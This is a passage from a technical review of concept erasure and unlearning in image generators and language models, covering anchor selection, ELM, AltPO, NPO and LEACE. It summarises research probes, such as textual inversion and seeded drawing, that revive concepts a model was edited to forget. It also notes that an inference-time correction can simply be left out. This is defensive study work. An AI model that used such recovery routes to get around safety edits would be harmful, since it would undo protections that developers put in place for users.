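$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{c\in E}\;\max_{a\in C}\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_0(a)\|^2+\lambda\|\epsilon_\theta(a)-\epsilon_0(a)\|^2\Big]$$

where $C$ is a vocabulary of possible targets. Suppose the current target for "English springer" is "Clumber spaniel". In the outer minimisation, the erasure term makes the edited model respond to "English springer" as the original responds to "Clumber spaniel". The preservation term keeps the response to "Clumber spaniel" itself from changing.

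The inner maximisation chooses the target. It avoids synonyms, because the model already responds to "springer spaniel" much as it does to "English springer", which makes the erasure term small. The preservation term is largest for the concept that the editing has disturbed most, usually a close neighbour. The method updates the model after each adjustment of the target, then repeats. The target can also be a weighted mixture of several concepts, which lets the search use gradients instead of trying every word.

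The erasure term alone would favour something as remote as a French horn. The preservation term is zero for every concept until the weights change, so it can't counteract this at the start. In practice, the search covers only the 100 concepts whose embeddings are closest to the target's, so the replacement depends largely on the vocabulary. When the vocabulary was a list of similar objects written by ChatGPT, the search replaced "church" with "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine", and churches kept appearing in the pictures. With this list, the classifier's top five guesses omitted the erased class in only 42 percent of pictures across five erased classes, compared with 93 percent when the vocabulary was the list of ImageNet classes.

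In the main comparison, the researchers erased five of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes at a time and tried to keep the other five.

| Method | Erased class not in top five (%) | Kept class in top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 | 97.6 |
| ESD | 88.9 | 56.1 |
| UCE | 100.0 | 49.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8 | 66.5 |
| MACE | 97.6 | 72.8 |
| AGE | 95.7 | 95.6 |

AGE preserves far more than the others at a similar level of erasure, though the methods differ in more than their targets. The kept classes, which include golf balls and petrol pumps, have little to do with the erased ones, yet most methods damaged them badly. Damage that stays among related concepts when a developer erases one concept may spread further when they erase several at once. In a test with 25 erased concepts, a model edited with UCE could draw almost nothing it was meant to keep. AGE with a vocabulary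 of common English words erased and preserved only about 2 percentage points more than ESD. With other vocabularies, it preserved much more but erased less.

### Siblings, parents and looser anchors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about distance in *SELECT* (2025, revised 2026). They tested ten concepts with the same erasure method, changing only the kind of anchor. Anchors that overlapped with the target suppressed it least, and remote anchors did the most damage to everything else. The best balance came from what they call sibling exclusive concepts, which belong to the same parent category as the target but don't share its defining features.

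Their method, also called SELECT, uses a language model to propose siblings. It discards candidates that share the target's associations, since replacing "blood" with an anchor that also suggests "red", "wound" and "stain" might lead the model to generate blood again. Among the rest, it favors candidates that fit naturally into the original prompts, measured by how well a language model predicts the sentence after the swap. The best candidate becomes the anchor, and others are added to the list of concepts to preserve.

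Zhang and colleagues used SPEED, an editing method that calculates weights directly, to compare this with an empty prompt and with a fixed general anchor such as "sky" or "ground". The figures are averages over nine objects.

| Anchor | Target still recognised (%) | Synonym still recognised (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 |
| General | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 |
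| SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 |

Here the empty prompt left the target in place, whereas in Bui and colleagues' experiments it removed the target but harmed neighbouring concepts. SPEED does more to protect other concepts, which may explain the difference. The result also depends on the concept, since with the empty prompt the classifier still recognised 97.5 percent of dogs but only 17.5 percent of corgis. SELECT's advantage in the table comes partly from its preservation list, which the other two anchors didn't have. For celebrities, SELECT improved the overall balance with SPEED but did slightly worse with MACE than the plain anchor "a person".

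Broader categories remain in use. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, follow a fixed rule of taking the category above the target, such as "dog" for "English springer" and "building" for "church". If they can't find a suitable category, they use something similar but clearly distinct. Their method works on flow matching models, which predict a direction of travel from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. At each step, it compares the directions for the anchor and the target:

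$$\Delta v=v(a)-v(c),\qquad s=\frac{v_{\text{user}}\cdot\Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}$$

A strongly negative $s$ means the user's picture is heading for the target. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the method adds $\gamma(\tau-s)$ units of movement towards the anchor. With the paper's settings of $\tau=-15$ and $\gamma=3$, a picture with $s=-25$ gets 30 units of added movement, which brings its score to 5, while a picture with $s=-2$ gets none.

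Across twelve kinds of object, the classifier recognised the erased object in 3.3 percent of pictures and other objects in 86.3 percent. For an adapted version of Concept Ablation, the figures were 4.2 and 81.6 percent. The test used only 20 pictures per concept, but it suggests that a broad anchor needn't cause much damage if the correction applies only to pictures moving toward the target concept. The model's weights don't change, so anyone who has them can leave out the correction.

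*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of replacement "inherently subjective". A developer could replace Barack Obama with "person", "African American" or "U.S. president". The paper also describes a problem with SUMA, an earlier method that looks for a reference close to the target by learning an embedding for the target and stopping early. These early embeddings can quickly come to represent the target itself, which leaves little to erase.

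Their own method treats the anchor as a limit on how far the concept may drift, and doesn't require the model to reach it. Using cosine similarity, it penalises the model when either of these quantities is positive:

$$\mathrm{sim}(Wc,W_0c)-m_{\text{push}},\qquad m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(Wc,W_0a)}{\mathrm{sim}(W_0c,W_0a)}$$

The push makes the new representation of the target differ enough from the old one. The pull makes it keep a set fraction of its original similarity to the anchor. Suppose the similarity to "professional" starts at 0.9 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "street performer". With $m_{\text{pull}}=0.4$, the value used in the paper, these similarities must stay above 0.36 and 0.16. In the paper's tests on celebrities, artists and well-known characters or products, this method balanced erasing the target and preserving other concepts better than the methods it was compared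 with. Those other concepts included people like Will Smith, whom the method was not told to preserve when it erased Obama.

### Avoidance and destruction

A model that draws something else when prompted for a concept may still be able to draw that concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an erasure method might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to draw the concept, but the model still can. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept by any route.

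They applied several methods to ten objects and three artists' styles, and probed the results in four ways:

- They searched for inputs that brought the concept back. One technique, textual inversion, learns a new embedding from pictures of the concept.
- They gave the model visual context, either a picture with a part missing or a picture that the original model had begun.
- They added extra noise at each drawing step, so that the model explored pictures it would normally miss, and kept the result most similar to the concept.
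- They followed how the pictures changed as the erasure grew stronger.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. The last column is for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Original model drew first 10 of 50 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
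| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

With an ordinary prompt, all six methods appear to work. The other tests show that UCE and both versions of ESD leave much more of the concept recoverable. Gradient ascent, which makes the concept less likely without specifying a replacement, resists the probes best but damages unrelated concepts most. The task vector method, which trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more and then moves the weights the opposite way, also specifies no replacement and has a milder form of the same trade-off. STEREO, which searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them, resists such searches but is weaker when the original model has begun the picture.

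The choice of reference can't explain all of this. ESD-x and ESD-u have the same target and differ only in which weights they change, yet textual inversion recovered the concept about twice as often from ESD-x. A method that edits only the connection to the prompt leaves most of the model's ability to draw the concept intact, whichever reference it uses.

As the erasure grew stronger, ESD's pictures became more like the varied ones the model draws without a prompt, then changed little. Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to settle on one nearby replacement. Lu and colleagues expected this, because a model with intact guidance but no ability to draw the concept should draw the closest thing it still can. They acknowledge that a method based on avoidance could also produce a consistent replacement, and that some methods don't fit neatly into either group.

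High probe scores are also weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than they look. Textual inversion was designed to teach generators new subjects from a few pictures, so it might succeed with a model that had never seen the concept. A picture begun by the original model already contains some information about the concept. The comparison didn't include a model trained without the concepts, which would have shown how much of each score comes from the probe itself. The differences between methods are still informative, because all of them were tested the same way.

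### Whether an anchor represents absence

AGE, SELECT and Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring all judge a replacement by how well it suppresses the erased concept and how little it disturbs others. None of them tests whether a model that had never learned the concept would draw the same thing. When AGE erased "nudity", for example, the replacements it found along the way included "model", "drawing" and "toy". These may be useful replacements, but a toy is not a depiction of a person without nudity.

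Lu and colleagues give a reason to take the unconditional output more seriously. A generator given a meaningless string such as "asdf hjasfk" produces a coherent picture of something unrelated. If erasure makes a name as meaningless as that string, the name should produce a picture much like those for an empty prompt. But many names keep some meaning after the concept is erased. "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat", and "in the style of Van Gogh" still mentions a style, so a model that had never seen either concept would probably produce a cat for the first and a painting for the second.

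The right reference for a name like "English springer" depends largely on the text encoder. Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of these experiments, uses an encoder that was trained separately. If a developer retrained only the part that draws, without any pictures of springers, the encoder would probably still place "English springer" close to other spaniels, and the model would draw some kind of dog. A related breed or "dog" is then a plausible reference. If the developer also retrained the encoder, the name might have very little effect on what the model draws, which makes the unconditional output a plausible reference.

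Even in the first case, a single related breed is too specific a replacement. A generator that had never seen a springer would presumably draw various breeds, much as the classifier trained without cats spread its guesses over several animals. Replacing "springer" with "Clumber spaniel" in every request creates a firm association that no training data supports. "Dog" covers the right variety of breeds, but it includes springers, so some may still appear.

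The retrained model that Gandikota and colleagues describe still produced some nudity. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on data filtered to remove explicit pictures, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. On 4,703 prompts chosen to provoke inappropriate pictures, it produced 417 with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. The comparison is imperfect because some explicit pictures may have passed the filter and the two versions differ in other ways. Still, a developer who redirects "naked person" to the anchor "dressed person" is aiming for zero, and so is deciding what the model should draw rather than estimating what it would draw without the data.

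Lu and colleagues say that even the ideal result is often unclear, and ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove related styles such as Edvard Munch's. Retraining without Van Gogh's paintings would show how much the model's rendering of Munch's style depended on them. With an anchor, the developer has to decide whether to protect Munch's style, and the edited model reflects that decision.

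## Generic, plausible and next-best answers in language models

Someone who has never heard of an author can still talk fluently about the author's books and guess at the details. A language model does much the same with an unfamiliar name, because it always has to produce a next word. One candidate reference for a concept's absence is therefore what a fluent speaker without the knowledge would say. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should answer sensibly about people it has never encountered, even if it makes the answers up. They count incoherent answers about forgotten people as damage to the model, and add that such answers can reveal what a developer removed.

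### Who's Harry Potter?

In practice, researchers need to estimate what a model that never learned the concept would output, without training such a model. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made an early attempt in *Who's Harry Potter?*, using Llama-2-7B and the Harry Potter novels. For every word in the books, they tried to estimate what a model that had not been trained on them would have predicted next, which they call the generic prediction.

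Their first step goes in the opposite direction. They train a copy of the model further on the books, which makes it more inclined to mention Harry Potter. This "reinforced" copy completes "His best friends were" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, even when nothing else in the prompt refers to the books. Words that score higher in the copy than in the original model probably owe their scores to the books, so the method subtracts the increase:

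$$z_{\text{generic}}=z_0-\alpha\max(0,\;z_{\text{reinforced}}-z_0)$$

Here $z_0$ and $z_{\text{reinforced}}$ are the two models' logits for a word, and $\alpha$ is 5.

The subtraction fails if the original model ranks "Ron" first and "Hermione" second, but the copy, after further training on the plot, reverses them. The formula then lowers the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" on top. The subtraction also has little effect where the original model already gives one word almost all the probability, because further training hardly changes the scores.

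The second step therefore replaces the names. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 suggest ordinary substitutes for about 1,500 expressions, such as "Jon" for "Harry", "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The original model reads the altered text, and its scores become $z_0$ in the formula, while the reinforced copy reads the unaltered text. (This replacement also has a causal reading, as an intervention on the name.)

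Take the sentence "Harry Potter studies", with made-up scores for three possible next words:

| Next word | Original model, generic name | Reinforced model, "Harry Potter" | Increase | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 − 5 × 3.0 = −13.0 |
| at | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 3.0 |
| the | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.0 |

"The" has the highest generic score, so it becomes the training label for the word after "Harry Potter studies". The prompt keeps the real name, and the model learns to continue it like any other name. Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. Making the model treat "Harry" as "Jon" everywhere would be simpler, but someone could then recover the story by swapping the names in a prompt and swapping them back in the reply.

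Replacing names with substitutes can produce contradictions. For example, the model would learn from "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" that Harry introduces himself as Jon. To prevent this, the method leaves repeated names out of the loss and lowers the scores of substitutes for names that have already appeared.

In the experiment, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero over 120 training steps, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. A model that had never read the books would probably give "the" a lower probability. The method trains on only the top-scoring word in the generic prediction, so it discards the other words.

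The finished model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. Its familiarity score for the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on general tests fell slightly. The subtraction alone didn't work even on basic prompts, and replacing the names alone damaged general abilities more than the combined method did.

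Multiple-choice questions gave a less favourable result. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) found that the model still answered 58.6 percent of four-option questions about Harry Potter correctly, compared with 66.4 percent for the original. The method had changed the model's writing far more than its ability to recognise correct answers. But a model trained without the novels might also score well by drawing on reviews and encyclopedia articles.

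Eldan and Russinovich expected non-fiction to be harder to make a model forget, because it has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. A principle of virology, for example, has no obvious generic substitute, whereas a character's name can be replaced with a common one like "Jon".

### The model's idea of a novice

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the method that Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues propose, needs no substitute names. It asks the original model how a text would continue if a novice had written it, and how it would continue if an expert had. If $c_+$ is an introduction such as "As a novice in bioweapons:" and $c_-$ is the same introduction for an expert, the target for the next word $y$ after the text $x$ is

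$$r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_0(y\mid c_+,x)}{p_0(y\mid c_-,x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose a technical word has a probability of 0.30 with no introduction, 0.10 with the novice introduction and 0.40 with the expert one. At $\eta=1$, its weight falls to 0.30 × (0.10/0.40) = 0.075. A vague word with probabilities of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.04 rises to 0.05 × (0.20/0.04) = 0.25 and overtakes it. If the expert introduction changes nothing because the text already reads as an expert's, $\eta=1$ gives exactly the novice's probabilities. A larger $\eta$ goes past them, much as ESD goes past the unconditional output in image generators.

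On the biology questions in WMDP, ELM reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.4 to 29.7 percent, close to the 30.5 percent that RMU reached with random activations. The difference was larger on Llama-3-8B, where accuracy was 33.3 percent with ELM and 49.4 percent with RMU. Replacing ELM's novice target with random scores left Zephyr's accuracy at 57.9 percent, so the novice target accounts for much of the forgetting.

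ELM's text was also more fluent than RMU's on Zephyr, measured by how predictable it was to another language model. However, Mekala and colleagues found that this measure can give good scores to endless repetition. For Zephyr, ELM also needed an extra training step on text sampled from the novice target, because without it the model wrote gibberish about the erased subjects. Larger models didn't need this step.

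This reference depends on how the model portrays a novice, as does the novice prompt in the early WMDP method. When asked how the genomes of two virus families affect vaccine development, the edited model began its answer with "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and soon added that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. A novice might well guess badly, but the remark about danger looks more like a refusal. ELM also somewhat reduced the accuracy that the researchers wanted to preserve on related subjects.

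### Training on alternative answers

With question-and-answer data, a developer can supply the guesses directly. In AltPO, a method from Mekala and colleagues, the model generates plausible answers that change the facts in the original answer. The method then applies the DPO loss described for refusals, with a generated answer as the preferred reply and the true answer as the rejected one.

They tested AltPO on TOFU, where the model had to forget 10 percent of the authors. GPT-4o mini judged whether the replies made sense and fitted the question. AltPO scored 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for DPO with refusals and 0.20 for NPO, which has no preferred reply. AltPO also passed TOFU's comparison with the retrained model, with a p-value of 0.74.

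Training on the invented answers without also rejecting the true ones did not produce this result. The p-value was about $10^{-12}$, a clear failure. A model can learn to give an invented answer and still rate the true one as more likely than other false answers.

Training on only one invented answer per question can also teach the model to give that answer as confidently as it gave the original. Mekala and colleagues therefore sample five. The p-value was 0.06 with one alternative and 0.74 with five, but fell to 0.25 with ten. The average probability that the model gave its own replies about the forgotten authors fell from 0.99 before unlearning to 0.87 after training with one alternative, 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. For the retrained model, which had never seen these authors, the average was 0.89, so it was more confident in its guesses than the usual version of AltPO, with five alternatives.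 Lower confidence is useful if a program filters out uncertain answers, but it differs from the retrained model's behavior.

The invented answers have to differ from the truth, so they exclude guesses that happen to be right. For the French author, they might be "English", "Spanish" and "German" but never "French", which the retrained model gives 20 percent of the time. A model that was not trained on the forget set could supply the guesses instead. Mekala and colleagues tried this with the original Llama-2, which had not been trained on the fictional authors, and it worked about as well as using invented answers.

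### Do alternative answers implant falsehoods?

The obvious objection is that this trains a model to say false things. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, tested it on 200 real public figures. They divide the accuracy lost on questions the model should still answer by the accuracy lost on questions about what it should forget, so a lower ratio means less damage to retained knowledge. The results below are for Llama-3-8B. "Altered passages" means ordinary fine-tuning on rewritten biographies.

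| Method | Accuracy lost on forgotten questions (points) | Accuracy lost on retained questions (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 45.5 | 12.8 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 57.2 | 18.9 | 0.33 |
| Refusal training | 40.6 | 17.9 | 0.44 |
| AltPO | 64.3 | 39.4 | 0.61 |
| Altered passages | 29.9 | 38.9 | 1.30 |

The methods in the table cause different amounts of forgetting, and damage to retained knowledge may grow faster than forgetting, so comparing the ratios isn't perfectly fair. Still, the altered passages harmed retained knowledge more than the knowledge they were meant to replace.

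Ye and colleagues trace part of the damage to contradictions between the invented passages. Many pipelines generate each passage separately, so Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and Tokyo in another. Nearly half the pairs of altered passages changed the model's weights in conflicting directions, compared with fewer than 10 percent of pairs of true passages. Making the false biography consistent reduced the damage to other knowledge but took more computation. The researchers also report that models trained on false answers give more made-up answers on unrelated subjects.

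Making the alternative answers consistent avoids contradictions, but it conflicts with the reason for using several. Mekala and colleagues want the model to see different answers so that it doesn't settle on any of them. A consistent biography is easier to learn, but the model then learns a false belief about a real person, whereas the guesses of someone who knew nothing about that person would vary.

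False beliefs may also be hard to remove. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), a study of false facts in general, gave models the wrong capitals for some countries and then continued training on text that left those countries out. In one experiment, replies beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals suppressed the false answers, but a developer who wants a model to forget the truth can't train on it.

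Yoon and colleagues reply to the concern about hallucination that a retrained model would make things up too, but this doesn't cover a falsehood that the developer chose and trained into the model. Retraining might lead a model to guess that a stranger was born in London, but it wouldn't teach the model a complete false life story. Mekala and colleagues leave open whether a model should guess or say "I don't know", and suggest that developers settle this in a further step after forgetting.

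### Suppression without a stated target

Gradient ascent and NPO avoid inventing anything because they only push the old answer down. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This quantity has no lower limit. In a simple classifier, *Negative Preference Optimization* shows that the push stays about as strong after the model has stopped predicting the old answer, so the weights keep moving and the model soon produces gibberish. NPO takes the DPO loss and deletes the preferred answer:

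$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO's gradient on an example is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2q^\beta/(1+q^\beta)$, where $q$ is the ratio inside the brackets. The multiplier starts at 1. With $\beta=1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer has a hundredth of its original probability, so that example has little further effect on the model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

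Neither formula mentions another answer, and *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) criticises NPO for lacking a positive signal. But probabilities have to add up to 1, so whatever the old answer loses must go somewhere. If only its score changes, every other answer $y'$ grows in proportion to its original probability:

$$p_\theta(y'\mid x)\;\to\;\frac{p_0(y'\mid x)}{1-p_0(y\mid x)}$$

When a model is trained by penalising its original answer, the implicit standard for absence is the original model with that answer removed. Eldan and Russinovich illustrate the problem with the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Suppose the model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.55, "Hermione" 0.44 and everything else 0.01. Removing "Ron" raises "Hermione" to 0.98, an answer that still depends on knowledge of the books. Penalising an answer can also damage unrelated knowledge. If the text continues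 "Hello. My name is" with "Harry", penalising "Harry" mainly teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is".

### When the next-best answer is a paraphrase

The next-best answer is often the same fact in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025). They used NPO to make a small Llama model forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors, then asked it which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of those authors, writes in. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English."

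| Score (lower counts as better forgetting) | Before | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Word overlap with it (ROUGE-L) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Truth ratio (inverted) | 0.63 | 0.34 |

All three scores improved substantially while the content of the answer stayed the same. Gradient ascent scored zero on all three with a reply that repeated the word "always".

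English is also an easy guess, so this reply alone doesn't prove a leak. Another reply is harder to explain as a guess. When asked for a book by Xin Lee Williams on the same theme as "The Town That Drowned", a model treated with NPO still named "The Village That Vanished", the exact title it was supposed to forget, even though the probability of the original sentence had fallen to 0.17.

Li and colleagues also checked whether such cases were typical. They sampled many answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The most probable group was the closest, and NPO's replies were almost as close. They were also considerably closer than the replies of a retrained model, which show how close a model can get by lucky guesses. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first made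 the most probable alternatives more likely. Gradient ascent later destroyed these along with everything else, while NPO preserved them.

Wang and colleagues found that NPO doesn't depend on the exact wording of the forget set. On WMDP, it worked about as well when a language model had rewritten the texts or when about 30 percent of their tokens were hidden. But they measured this with multiple-choice questions, which wouldn't show whether the model still paraphrases the content in free-form answers.

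To counter squeezing, Li and colleagues suppress the model's own favourite answers along with the original one. Their simpler version, BS-T, replaces the single forbidden word $y$ with a weighted mixture:

$$t=(1-\lambda)\,e_y+\lambda\,q_k$$

Here $e_y$ puts all its weight on the forbidden word, and $q_k$ is the model's current distribution over its $k$ most likely words. With $\lambda=0.2$, a value from the paper, "Ron" starts with about 91 percent of the weight and "Hermione" with about 9 percent. If "Hermione" becomes more likely during training, its share of the weight rises. A second version, BS-S, samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that reason before answering, also trains against the model's latest answers in each round, but it trains the model to prefer a false alternative.

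The improvement on TOFU's combined score for forgetting and usefulness was small. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 10 percent of the authors to forget, BS-S scored 0.64, NPO 0.63 and the retrained model 0.65. This fits Li and colleagues' complaint that standard scores miss paraphrases. Their evidence on meaning is hard to interpret for the new methods because the judging model's instructions describe identical meaning as a success, although the aim was for answers to differ.

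When the next-best answers were also suppressed, BS-T said that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in "the Taiwanese dialect", and BS-S invented a book called "The Streetpiece That Split". Nobody chose these false answers, and they are less natural guesses than "English". The methods can also remove more than retraining would. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, a retrained model scored 0.14 for reproducing passages and 0.30 for knowing facts from them, while BS-T and BS-S scored zero on both. They scored 0.39 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.69 for the retrained model.

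## No information left in the internal representation

After NPO, a model stopped giving its original sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language but stated the same fact in other words. To rule out every possible wording, a developer could look for the concept in the network's activations instead of its answers. By this standard, a concept is absent when nobody can work out anything about it from the activations. The network computes its answers from the activations, so if they contain no information about the concept, the answers can't either.

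### What a predictor can learn from activations

Researchers check for leftover information by training a separate predictor on the activations. Suppose a network reads many short biographies of authors, each labeled $Z$ for whether the author writes in French. The predictor guesses $Z$ from the activations $h$. If $h$ contains no information about $Z$, the predictor can do no better than make the same guess for every biography, based on how common each label is.

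Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, use the term guardedness for this condition. The activations guard the label against a family $V$ of predictors if, for every loss function $\ell$ under consideration,

$$\min_{\eta\in V}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\eta(h),Z)\big]=\min_{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(b,Z)\big]$$

The left side is the lowest average loss that any predictor $\eta$ in the family can reach, and the right side is the lowest average loss for a constant guess $b$. With two equally common labels and cross-entropy loss, a constant guess of 50 percent gives an average loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The activations guard the label if no predictor in the family achieves a lower average loss than that.

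If the family $V$ contains every possible function, the activations must have exactly the same distribution for both labels, which is very hard to achieve or even check. Belrose and colleagues therefore study linear predictors, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. They allow any loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy and squared error.

Activations guard a label against linear predictors when no such predictor can do better than a constant guess. This provably happens exactly when the average activation is the same for every class. With a convex loss, replacing each activation with its class average can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the class averages are all equal, the predictor then gets the same input every time, so it can't beat a constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a linear predictor can use the difference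 to lower its cross-entropy loss.

### Erasing a concept with the mean

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Its formula is

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW\,(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over all the data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the average $\mu$ from the activation.
2. Multiply by $W$, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
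3. Use $P$ to keep only the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the label.
4. Undo the rescaling with $W^{+}$ and subtract the result from the original activation.

Writing $Q=W^{+}PW$ shows what happens to the erased part:

$$r(h)=(h-Qh)+Q\mu$$

LEACE replaces $Qh$, the part of the activation that varies with the label, with the same part of the average activation. For example, a layer might have two uncorrelated activations. The first averages 6 for authors who write in French and 2 for an equal number of others, while the second averages 2 for both groups. The overall average is (4, 2), so LEACE turns an activation of (7, 5) into (4, 5). Replacing $Qh$ with zero instead would give (0, 5).

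Setting the first position to zero would guard the label just as well, since both groups would then average 0 there. Belrose and colleagues prove that guardedness depends only on which directions the edit removes, not on what constant it adds. So even a precise definition of "no information" does not determine the replacement value. LEACE uses the mean because this keeps the average squared change to the activations as small as possible.

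Two methods can meet the same standard of erasure but damage a model by very different amounts. Belrose and colleagues removed linear information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. They worked from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. They compared LEACE with an earlier method, SAL, which leaves zero in the erased part and ignores correlations between activations. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. The loss after SAL was worse than the 2.90 that a predictor using only token frequencies would score. Erasing random directions had no effect. The experiment doesn't show how much of SAL's extra damage came from leaving zero and how much came from ignoring correlations.

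### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups can have the same average activation and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one activation is always 0 for English authors, while for French authors it is +1 in 90 percent of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so the activation linearly guards the label. But a predictor that only checks whether the activation is zero gets every case right. Non-linear predictors can make this check, and the later layers of a neural network are also non-linear.

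Even a linear score can be informative in this example. Labeling every author with an activation above 0.5 as French, and the rest as English, is right for all the English authors and 90 percent of the French ones. The theorem still holds because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Under cross-entropy, the rare cases at −9 add so much loss that they cancel a linear predictor's gains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that equal averages don't guarantee that every linear score is uninformative by AUROC, a measure of how often a score ranks a member of one group above a member of the other.

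Belrose and colleagues' test on gender bias also shows limits. They took activations from the language model BERT for short biographies and used LEACE to remove gender, after which logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical difference between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations. This may be because the average activations for men and women can be equal over all biographies but still differ among nurses. For a similar reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of a task.

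Removing non-linear information is much harder. Belrose and colleagues note that earlier methods designed against one kind of non-linear predictor didn't protect well against others. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear predictor without destroying other information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

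Guardedness is also sometimes stricter than ignorance. An image classifier retrained without cats would presumably still have different activations for cats and dogs, because the pictures differ. A language model that has never encountered an author may still guess the author's language from the name. A developer who erased all such differences would remove information that the model gets from its input, which was not part of what it was meant to forget.

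### Replacing a component

Researchers face the same choice of replacement value when they ablate a neuron, an attention head (which moves information between words) or a whole layer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a method *total ablation* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the network's input, as a constant or a random number can be. In a *partial ablation*, the value may still depend on the input.

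| Method | Replacement value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Total |
| Mean ablation | The component's average value over a dataset | Total |
| Resample ablation | Its value for another input, drawn at random | Total |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss | Total |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value for a matched input with the relevant detail changed | Partial |
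| Gaussian noise | Its original value plus random noise | Partial |

Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a matched input. In one common test, the matched input is the same sentence with different names, so the new value contains no information about the original names but may still reflect the rest of the sentence. This keeps the replacement consistent with what other components compute, but researchers have to design suitable pairs of inputs for each task.

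The first four methods all remove every trace of the input from the component, but they can lead to very different outputs. So requiring the component to carry no information doesn't determine what value should replace its original one. RMU's random vector also meets this requirement when it replaces the activations for all hazardous text.

### Deletion and spoofing

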